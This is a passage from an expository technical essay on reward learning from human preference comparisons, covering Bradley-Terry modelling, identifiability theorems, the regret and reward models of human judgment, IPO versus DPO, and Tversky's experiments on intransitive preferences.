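Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used such a gamble to prove that even error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to determine the best behaviour. In their example, a system can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk that is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a win. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11, which makes the expected reward 0.5, but not if the win is worth 9, which makes it −0.5. In both cases, a person comparing the outcomes ranks the win first, the safe outcome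 second and the loss last. A reward function that values the win at 9 therefore fits all her comparisons even if the true value is 11, and she could not reveal the error by making more of them.

People might judge decisions instead of outcomes, and Knox and colleagues propose modelling them that way. Their model scores a decision by its regret, the expected reward a person gives up by not acting optimally. If a win is worth 11, taking the risk involves no regret, so someone who judges by regret would rate a losing attempt as highly as a winning one and prefer both to playing safe. If a win is worth 9, she would prefer playing safe to both. Her labels now reveal the better action, but only because she has already weighed the possible gains and losses. She has to be able to recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less realistic where people have less expertise.

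A chatbot's choice of response can also be a gamble. For example, a user who follows its medical advice may get better or worse. The KL penalty also prevents a trained policy from always giving the top-ranked response, so the choice in training is between mixtures of responses.

### Trade-offs across prompts

Magnitudes can matter even when outcomes are certain. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models that answer three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous error on a medical question, an improvement worth 100. The other has better style on the remaining two prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The stylish model wins two of the three comparisons, but the medically sound one is better overall by 99.6. If the medical correction were worth only 0.3, the stylish model would be better overall, yet the three comparisons would have the same results.

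Developers often have to choose between these advantages because the network has limited capacity and must stay close to the reference policy. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) adds that a model may be unable to tell which prompts call for which approach. Its example is backtracking, in which a model rechecks its own reasoning for mistakes. This wastes time on easy problems but can correct the answer on hard ones. Most of the backtracking the paper found in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 served no purpose, which suggests that the model could not tell when backtracking was necessary. Such a model needs one general approach, and the better one may narrowly lose most comparisons but win a few by a large margin.

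To see how annotators might judge backtracking, Zhao and colleagues generated two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning problems, one with backtracking and one without. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is sensible when both answers are correct, but a system that learned only from such preferences would learn to stop checking its work, even on problems where it needs to. The experiment did not train a model on the labels, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how much damage it does.

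Whitfill and Slocum turned the problem into an impossibility theorem. No algorithm that receives only ordinal labels can return the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof needs only two prompts:

1. Suppose developers can choose between two models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The first does better on prompt $x_1$, the second does better on prompt $x_2$, and they are the same on every other prompt.
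2. Take two possible preferences that agree about the responses to each prompt but weigh the prompts differently. One gives more weight to $x_1$ and favours $\pi_1$, while the other gives more weight to $x_2$ and favours $\pi_2$.
3. Both preferences produce the same labels, however many pairs of responses the developers ask about.
4. An algorithm that sees only the labels must return the same model in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

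Choosing at random would not help, because the algorithm would be wrong half the time or more for at least one of the two preferences.

The theorem assumes that preferences between models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, as von Neumann and Morgenstern required. This makes the result stronger, because it holds even for someone whose preferences are that orderly. The preferences also belong to one person or organisation, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer, so the difficulty does not come from disagreement between people. The theorem is about what an algorithm can guarantee. An algorithm could still choose well most of the time, and the theorem does not limit how much is lost when it chooses badly. The theorem also assumes that each label reports the preference correctly, which leaves open whether an annotator's mistakes could supply the missing information.

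The two preferences in the proof agree about more than the ranking of responses. They also agree about every gamble between responses to the same prompt. Developers could therefore use gambles to measure a cardinal utility for each prompt separately and still not know which model is better, because each prompt's scale would have its own unit. According to another of Whitfill and Slocum's results, two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ give the same preferences between models exactly when

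$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The constant $b(x)$ may differ between prompts, because every model answers every prompt and so gets the same total from these constants. The factor $a$ must be the same for every prompt, because it sets how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a gain on another. To learn this relative worth, we have to ask a question that covers more than one prompt, such as which of two errors a person would rather see corrected, or which of two models she prefers. Whitfill and Slocum say that comparing two whole models could take an annotator weeks, and they ask annotators for payment amounts instead.

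### What each kind of data determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines how much developers could learn from different kinds of data if they had an unlimited supply. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since no learning algorithm could use that data to tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same optimal policy. Otherwise, the algorithm may settle on a reward function that leads to the wrong policy.

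In a task with many steps, each step takes the system from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a new state $s'$ and yields a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The return $G$ of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, with the reward after $t$ steps multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

| Unlimited data | What they determine | Enough for an optimal policy? |
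|---|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons of sequences of any length | The order of the rewards for single steps and which of them are zero, sometimes more | Not always |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of full-length sequences | Returns, up to an added constant | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over full-length sequences | Returns, up to a positive factor and an added constant | Yes |

Noiseless comparisons sometimes determine more than an order because rewards add up over time. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a person finds one step of one kind exactly as good as two consecutive steps of another. The single step must then be worth 1.9 times as much as each of the other two. This works only if the task contains such a tie. Skalse and colleagues found that ties determine all the ratios between rewards in some tasks, while comparisons determine none of them in others.

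"Boltzmann-noisy" means that the Bradley-Terry formula holds for returns. A person prefers sequence $\xi_1$ to sequence $\xi_2$ with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(\eta\,[G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)]\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The number $\eta$ is her choice sharpness, or how quickly her choices become certain as the difference in return grows. If developers know $\eta$ and $p$, they can work out that difference. Comparing every sequence with one reference sequence then gives all the returns up to a constant. If the person also compares single steps with doing nothing, which has a return of zero, the formula gives the exact reward for each step. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), such comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy when the person can observe everything that happens.

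An annotator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does. A perfect annotator picks B over A every time, whether B's utility is 0.3 or 0.8, while one with a choice sharpness of 1 picks B 57% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. Similarly, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that there may be no unique optimal policy when preferences between sequences are deterministic, but an algorithm can find a nearly optimal one when the choice probabilities depend on hidden rewards.

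Skalse and colleagues assume that a person prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. Choices between lotteries then reveal magnitudes even if the person makes no mistakes, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But an arbitrary ranking of lotteries does not guarantee that a best policy exists, as *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves. For example, someone might like a policy better the more often it gives a particular answer, but dislike a policy that always gives it. For every policy there would then be a better one.

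### How much depends on the noise

Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy comparisons reveal how much better one option is than another only if the noise has the right form. If an annotator picks the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap in value between the options, her choices reveal only the ranking. Even when the error rate does depend on the gap, developers can infer the gap's size only if they know how the two are related.

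*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) contains an example with three outcomes. People choose the best over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80% of the time, and the best over the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic link function fits these frequencies with scores of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A link function made of straight lines fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that gives the best outcome 61% of the time and the worst 39% of the time has an expected score of −0.02 on the logistic scale, which makes it worse than the middle outcome, but 0.005 on the other scale, which makes it better. The margins are small, but even exact frequencies for all three pairs do not determine which answer is right. Almost all existing algorithms nevertheless rely on a known link function, according to *Sign-SZPO* (2025).

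Even when the form of the annotators' noise is known, their comparisons may not be enough to choose the best behaviour. Zhao and colleagues consider annotators who choose each response with a probability proportional to its utility, instead of to the exponential of its utility. Such an annotator chooses a response worth 0.2 over one worth 0.1 two thirds of the time, and one worth 0.8 over one worth 0.4 just as often. Multiplying all the utilities on one prompt by the same number leaves the annotator's choices unchanged, so we can't learn from them how much one prompt matters compared with another. Zhao and colleagues prove that training on unlimited comparisons of this kind can still produce a poor model.

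The logistic formula makes gaps in score comparable across prompts, but only by assuming that choice sharpness is the same on all of them. If annotators are twice as sharp about spelling as about medicine, the fitted gaps for spelling will be twice as large as they should be relative to those for medicine. Comparisons within each subject cannot reveal this error. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that scores for different subjects have no common basis if no training comparison connects those subjects.

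*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) goes further and lets both an annotator's attention and the answer she leans towards by default vary from pair to pair. Any reward function can then fit the choice frequencies, and more comparisons or a larger reward model can't narrow them down. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by fixing the amount of noise in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) examines a milder case, but even there, developers who also estimate the noise can scale up all the rewards and noise levels together without changing any predicted choice.

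Developers also need more data when the annotator is more reliable. With a choice sharpness of 20, she wrongly picks A over B about once in 400 comparisons if B's utility is 0.3, and about once in nine million if it is 0.8. With one comparison for each pair, as in most real datasets, she would very probably give the same labels in both cases. The reward model would have to estimate the missing frequencies from her judgments of similar responses.

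### Which changes of reward are harmless

Developers do not need the true reward function if the one they find leads to the same behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policies as they were. So does potential shaping, which adds a term that cancels out over a whole sequence:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. A robot might receive a bonus for entering a room and lose it, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. The change lowers the return of every full-length sequence that starts in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so it favours no policy over another. Developers can also move reward between the possible results of an action if the action's expected reward stays the same. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, rewards of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss could become 1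 and 0.

Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for a new reward function $R'$ to have the same optimal policies as the old one. There must be a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old rewards. $\Psi(s)$ is the highest expected return that a policy can achieve from $s$ under the new rewards. It can be anything, and bad actions can become much worse or almost good, as long as the best actions remain the best.

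An arbitrary increasing transformation can violate this condition, even if it leaves zero at zero. Changing (0, 0.3, 1) to (0, 0.8, 1) preserves the order but makes the previously better gamble worse. The best choice can also change without chance, when rewards are added over several steps. Suppose a system can finish a task in one step with a reward of −3, or in two steps with a reward of −1 each. The two-step route is better, with a total of −2. If its steps have a reward of −2 each, the total is −4 and the route is worse, although each step is still better than the −3 step. People who compared only single steps would give the same labels in both cases. Knox and colleagues prove that this can happen with clips of any fixed length.

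Even adding a constant to every reward can be harmful. Knox and colleagues give the example of a system that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the system gains 1 point for each step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. The difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the change, with or without Bradley-Terry noise. A chatbot avoids this problem because it gives one response to each prompt whatever its policy.

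If a chatbot could give the best response to every prompt, any change to its reward function that kept those responses on top would be harmless. Real models can't do this, so developers need a reward function that also ranks imperfect policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between the results of an action. For a chatbot, this means that developers can multiply all rewards by one positive factor and add a constant for each prompt without changing the ranking, which is the same freedom that Whitfill and Slocum found. With a KL penalty of fixed weight $\beta$, developers can no longer choose the factor freely, because doubling every reward changes the trained policy just as halving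 $\beta$ would.

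## How does the Bradley-Terry model get numbers from comparisons?

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people disagree about it or get it wrong. The fitted gap is the log-odds of the win rate $p$:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A response that beats another 75% of the time scores about 1.1 higher. The gap is 4.6 at a 99% win rate and 6.9 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% changes the choices of nine people in a thousand, yet it adds about twice as much to the gap as going from 50% to 75%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that training therefore gives small gains near certainty the same weight as much larger gains near an even split.

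### From noise to the logistic function

The usual justification for the log-odds is that people judge responses with some random error. Zeng and colleagues present a version in which a person picks $y_1$ if $r_1 + \varepsilon_1 > r_2 + \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are noise. The noise could come from one person's changing mood or from differences between people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute it to differences between people. They assume that each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each response, and that the only randomness is in which annotator gets the question.

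Suppose that both noise terms independently follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The chance that such a term falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Let $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$. If $\varepsilon_1$ equals $t$, the person picks $y_1$ whenever $\varepsilon_2$ is below $t + \Delta$. Averaging over all values of $t$, and substituting $s = e^{-t}$, gives

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\,e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}}\,dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

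which is the logistic function.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed noise in 1927, which gives a win rate of $\Phi(\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\Delta$ is measured in standard deviations of $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. Duncan Luce derived the logistic formula in 1959 without mentioning noise, by assuming that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. In 1977, John Yellott showed that if people choose among three or more options, and the noise is independent and has the same shape for each, only Gumbel noise produces choices that satisfy Luce's assumption. Choices between pairs don't require Gumbel noise, because any noise whose differences follow a logistic distribution gives the same win rates.

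The two link functions turn the same win rates into different relative gaps.

| Win rate | Logistic gap | Normal gap | Logistic gap as a multiple of the 75% gap | Normal gap as a multiple of the 75% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Suppose developers can either make an improvement that wins 99.9% of the time on one prompt or make improvements that win 75% of the time on each of five others. The single improvement has the higher total with logistic scores, 6.9 to 5.5, but the five smaller improvements have the higher total with normal scores, 3.4 to 3.1.

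It would take a lot of data to find out whether the logistic or the normal function is right. If B beats A 75% of the time and C beats B 75% of the time, the logistic function predicts that C beats A 90% of the time, and the normal function predicts 91%. Telling these apart would take nearly 3,000 judgments of A against C. The predicted chances of A winning differ by a much larger factor when the win rates are extreme. If both win rates are 99%, A should beat C about once in 10,000 comparisons under the logistic function and once in 600,000 under the normal one, but hardly anyone could collect enough judgments to check. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic function became standard for rating players because it fitted somewhat better and was mathematically convenient.

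Whitfill and Slocum tested the logistic assumption by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. The amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, and had thinner tails. But the amounts came from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution reflects real differences between the pairs as well as noise. We can't tell from it alone how the noise in people's judgments is distributed.

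### What the model assumes about people's judgments

The model assumes that each response has one score, which is the same for everyone and in every comparison. The odds then multiply along a chain, so if B beats A by 3 to 1 and C beats B by 3 to 1, C must beat A by 9 to 1. Cyclic preferences break this rule, and it can also fail when choices depend on the other options or when people have conflicting tastes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption by giving each response a distribution of scores, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

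The model also assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, not on how similar the responses are. Savage's boy violates this assumption, since he wavered between a pony and either of two bicycles but never between the two bicycles. The bicycles were presumably easy to compare because they had so much in common. Two answers that are identical except for one mistake are easy to compare for the same reason.

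The noise must also be equally large in every comparison. In practice, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the instructions, the annotators' expertise and disagreements about values. If pharmacists pick the right paracetamol dose over a wrong one 99% of the time and tired generalists do so 60% of the time, the difference in reward between the two doses is 4.6 when fitted to the pharmacists' labels and 0.4 when fitted to the generalists'.

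The loss function treats judgments as independent. But an annotator who likes long answers favors them in every comparison, so a thousand of her labels are less informative than one label from each of a thousand people. In Sun and colleagues' account of the noise, asking her the same question twice would add no information, because she would give the same answer.

Developers can fit the Bradley-Terry model even when people's choices don't follow it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on how often the developers compare each pair. Suppose the boy prefers the pony to the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time,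 the better bicycle to the pony 55% of the time, and the better bicycle to the ordinary one always. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit puts the pony 0.86 above the ordinary bicycle. If the developers compare the two bicycles ten times as often as each of the other pairs, that gap about doubles, to 1.74, although the boy's preferences haven't changed.

A perfect fit would not show that the scores measure value either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two separate sources that work independently. Developers create this situation when they pair the outputs of a strong model with those of a weak one and label the strong model's output as the winner. The score of a response is then

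$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models produce it. A response that the strong model gives nine times as often as the weak one gets a score of 2.2, even if nobody has ever judged it.

### Does frequency measure importance?

Whitfill and Slocum's objection, that correcting a typo can win as often as removing dangerous medical advice, is even more serious when the dangerous advice is hard to spot. Suppose that annotators who notice a mistake always pick the response without it, and those who don't notice choose at random. If a share $q$ of them notice, the better response wins with probability

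$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

If 98% of annotators notice a typo, the response without it wins 99% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. If 20% of them notice a wrong dose, the response with the correct dose wins 60% of comparisons, and the gap is 0.4. The fitted penalty for the typo is about eleven times the penalty for the wrong dose, because the win rate in this example measures only how visible a mistake is.

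The best defence of the model is that real pairs of responses usually differ in many ways at once. A typo decides the comparison when the responses are otherwise identical, but if one response has a typo and the other has a dull opening, many people will overlook the typo. Few people would accept a dangerous dose for the sake of a livelier opening, so a response with a dangerous dose will still lose unless the dose goes unnoticed. If all the other differences between responses act like logistic noise with a scale of 1, a response with a typo worth 0.1 corrected wins 52% of the time, and one with a dose worth 5 corrected wins 99.3% of the time. How often an improvement wins then reflects how much it matters, because only a large improvement can outweigh almost anything else that people might like about the other response.

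How often people choose an option should also track how strongly they prefer it when all the differences between the options are of one kind and everyone can see them. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, people learned what each event in a delivery game was worth in dollars, then compared short clips of a van's route. They chose a clip more often when its advantage was greater. *ResponseRank* reports simulations with known utilities, which suggest that ordinary Bradley-Terry training can recover some preference strength from choices alone. However, the simulated people were designed to make more mistakes when the utilities were close.

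Whitfill and Slocum collected payment amounts from real annotators for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted the amounts with 56% less squared error than the other. It had the advantage of being tested on the quantity it was trained on, but the result still suggests that choices leave out much of what people report about importance. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore most plausible where annotators can recognise the faults that matter and compare responses that differ in many other respects.

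### When everyone agrees

If one response wins every comparison with another, no finite gap between their rewards fits best, because widening the gap always brings the predicted probability closer to 100% and lowers the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the KL penalty can't keep the policy close to the reference policy in this case. Training multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. This factor grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, however large a $\beta$ the developers choose. The optimal policy therefore never gives the losing response, even if the reference policy gave it half the time.

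Small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With one annotator for each pair, every result is unanimous. This affects RLHF less than the theory suggests, because reward models don't fit the data closely enough to reach the extreme scores that unanimous results imply, and developers regularise them. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the policy in this way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the reward model that DPO omits as an important source of regularisation.

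Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues responded with identity preference optimisation (IPO). They began with a family of objectives,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the policy produces $y$, a fixed comparison policy produces $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing $\Psi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. IPO chooses $\Psi(p) = p$, so it maximises the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. In terms of $h(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the quantity used in DPO, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

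$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses throughout training. IPO sets a target gap of one half and penalises anything larger. When annotators disagree about a pair, the opposing labels pull the gap towards zero. With only two possible responses, win rates of 75%, 99% and 99.9% lead to gaps of 0.25, 0.49 and 0.499, so near-certain preferences no longer produce very large gaps. Suppose people always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the reference policy produces each half the time. IPO then produces $y_1$ 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, while DPO produces it every time in both cases.

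The original paper tested IPO with at most four possible responses and no language model. In one test, the data contained one judgment for each pair of three responses, and these judgments formed a consistent ranking. After training, DPO always gave the top response, whatever the value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target can be too small to correct a reference policy that strongly favours the worse response. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching the target multiplies the odds of the better response by about 148. If the reference policy was 1,000 times as likely to give the worse response, the trained policy will still be more likely to give it. IPO also sets the same target whether the worse response contains a typo or recommends a dangerous dose,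 so it limits the size of the gaps without making them reflect importance.

### When each pair gets one judgment

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula. One such ranking drew on 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A typical preference dataset has half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears only once. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ items requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to $N \log N$. With a typical preference dataset, fitting a separate score to each response would put every winner infinitely far above its loser, and no comparison would link one pair to another.

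A reward model therefore has to treat judgments of different pairs as repeated judgments of the same difference. It computes scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. If the response with corrected spelling wins in 990 of 1,000 otherwise unrelated pairs, the model can learn to add about 4.6 to the score for correct spelling. This works only if the embedding represents the relevant feature similarly across pairs. If a dangerous dose and a safe one have nearly the same embedding, the model can hardly learn to score them differently, even if the developers collect many more comparisons.

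Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's scores approach the true rewards, up to a constant, as the data grow. The proof requires the true reward to be a smooth enough function of the embedding, the network to come close to the best possible fit, and the annotators' noise to have the Bradley-Terry form. Even then, large gaps between rewards are hard to estimate. If the network predicts a win rate of 50.5% when the truth is 50%, its estimate of the gap is off by 0.02, but if it predicts 99.5% when the truth is 99%, the error is 0.7. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, but this makes it harder to learn how much worse a disastrous response is than a good one.

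### Is it enough to get the order right?

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need the gaps between scores. If a system generates many responses and returns the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order lead to the same choice. They therefore propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison without seeing the other response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward.

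The researchers compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and added errors to its labels. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as the error rate rose, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved results, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Since the simulated errors followed the logistic formula, the experiments don't show how either method handles the mistakes people actually make.

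The argument holds for picking the best of 500 finished responses, but not for training a policy with a KL penalty, where scores of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 6) lead to very different behaviour. Magnitudes also appear to affect how well training works. Pukdee and colleagues cite several 2025 papers which found that higher-variance rewards are more effective for teaching a language model. Doubling every score increases the variance without changing the order, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can differ in how well they train a policy.

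Knowing how strongly someone prefers one option to another can also help a model learn the order of her preferences. If she strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, she probably prefers B to C, which the two choices alone would not reveal. *ResponseRank* used simulated response times as a sign of preference strength and matched the performance of Bradley-Terry training while using 61–83% as much data.

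### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Even a perfectly measured gap between two clips of a system's behaviour could be a gap in something other than total reward. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not hit yet with a clip of a car that escapes such a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because only the second includes a collision, but most people would presumably prefer the second because they can see what is about to happen in the first.

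Regret takes this into account. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$V(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the highest total reward that the system can still obtain from state $s$. The speeding car has high regret because its final state is so much worse than its starting state. The other car has none if a scrape was the best it could do.

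To find out which quantity people use, Knox and colleagues taught subjects to play the delivery game, in which reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step on an ordinary road cost 1. The subjects then compared short clips. Excluding people who had not understood the task left 1,812 judgments from 50 subjects. Random guessing would have given an average prediction loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the model based on reward within the clip and 0.57 for the one based on regret. The regret model's advantage is modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice from 54% to 57%. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to nearly optimal routes more often when there was little data. Both models did well with plenty of data.

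*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that if people judge by regret but developers fit a model that assumes they judge by reward, the fitted number is closer to an advantage. An action's advantage is how far it falls short of the best action available, so every optimal action scores zero. A system that adds up these scores as rewards gets nothing for finishing a task well, and a small upward error in the scores could give it a higher total for continuing than for finishing.

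When a chatbot gives a single response, the two models predict the same preference. The responses being compared start from the same prompt and end the task, so the one with more reward also has less regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard way of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption. The predictions can differ when annotators judge part of a longer task, such as a few steps by an agent that is still working on a program. An annotator may then prefer the steps that leave the program in a better state, even if the other steps have achieved more so far.

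## Are human preferences transitive?

No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Psychologists looked for such cycles in several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s and found no clear cases. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) then designed options to produce cycles.

### Small differences that add up

Tversky's options were five gambles. Each paid a sum of money if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

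| Gamble | Payoff | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| 2 | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| 3 | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| 4 | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| 5 | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Participants read the payoff as a number but had to judge the chance of winning from the size of the black area. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the higher payoff. The difference in chances is four times as large between gambles 1 and 5, so the same people might choose the one with the better chance. They would then prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1.

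Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction. One student chose gamble 1 over gamble 2 in 75% of trials, 2 over 3 in 85%, 3 over 4 in 80%, 4 over 5 in 85%, and 5 over 1 in 85%.

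Tversky had selected these eight students for their earlier answers, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles. Only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in chances, and eight when he made the payoffs more alike.

Tversky's explanation was a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable, might hire the more experienced of two candidates unless their IQs differ by more than 3 points. If each of several candidates on a list has more experience than the one before but an IQ 2 points lower, the employer will prefer each candidate to the one before, yet prefer the first to the last because their IQs differ by more than 3 points.

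In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants instead of gambles. Tversky again selected participants, keeping 15 of 36, and adjusted the applicants' profiles to the difference in intellectual ability that each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20% that Tversky would have expected from students with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently. One student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when he saw his own cycles. When he heard the rule, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

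Cycles can arise even if people ignore nothing. Suppose someone rates responses A, B and C on accuracy, clarity and warmth:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If she adds up each response's ratings, all three total 6, so she is indifferent between them. But suppose she compares the responses one attribute at a time, and a difference of 2 points matters less than twice as much to her as a difference of 1 point. If each difference counts as its square root, A gains 1.41 over B for accuracy and loses 1 each for clarity and warmth, so she prefers B. By the same arithmetic, she prefers C to B and A to C.

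Tversky proved that when people compare options by adding up their differences on three or more attributes, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. He thought people would be more likely to compare options attribute by attribute if they saw one attribute at a time, and more likely to judge each option as a whole if they saw one option at a time. If he was right, asking annotators which of two responses is more accurate, then which is clearer, then which is warmer could encourage cycles in their overall judgments.

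### Changing rankings

A person whose choices form a cycle may have a transitive ranking every time she chooses. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and where she teaches depends on the day.

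| Day | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

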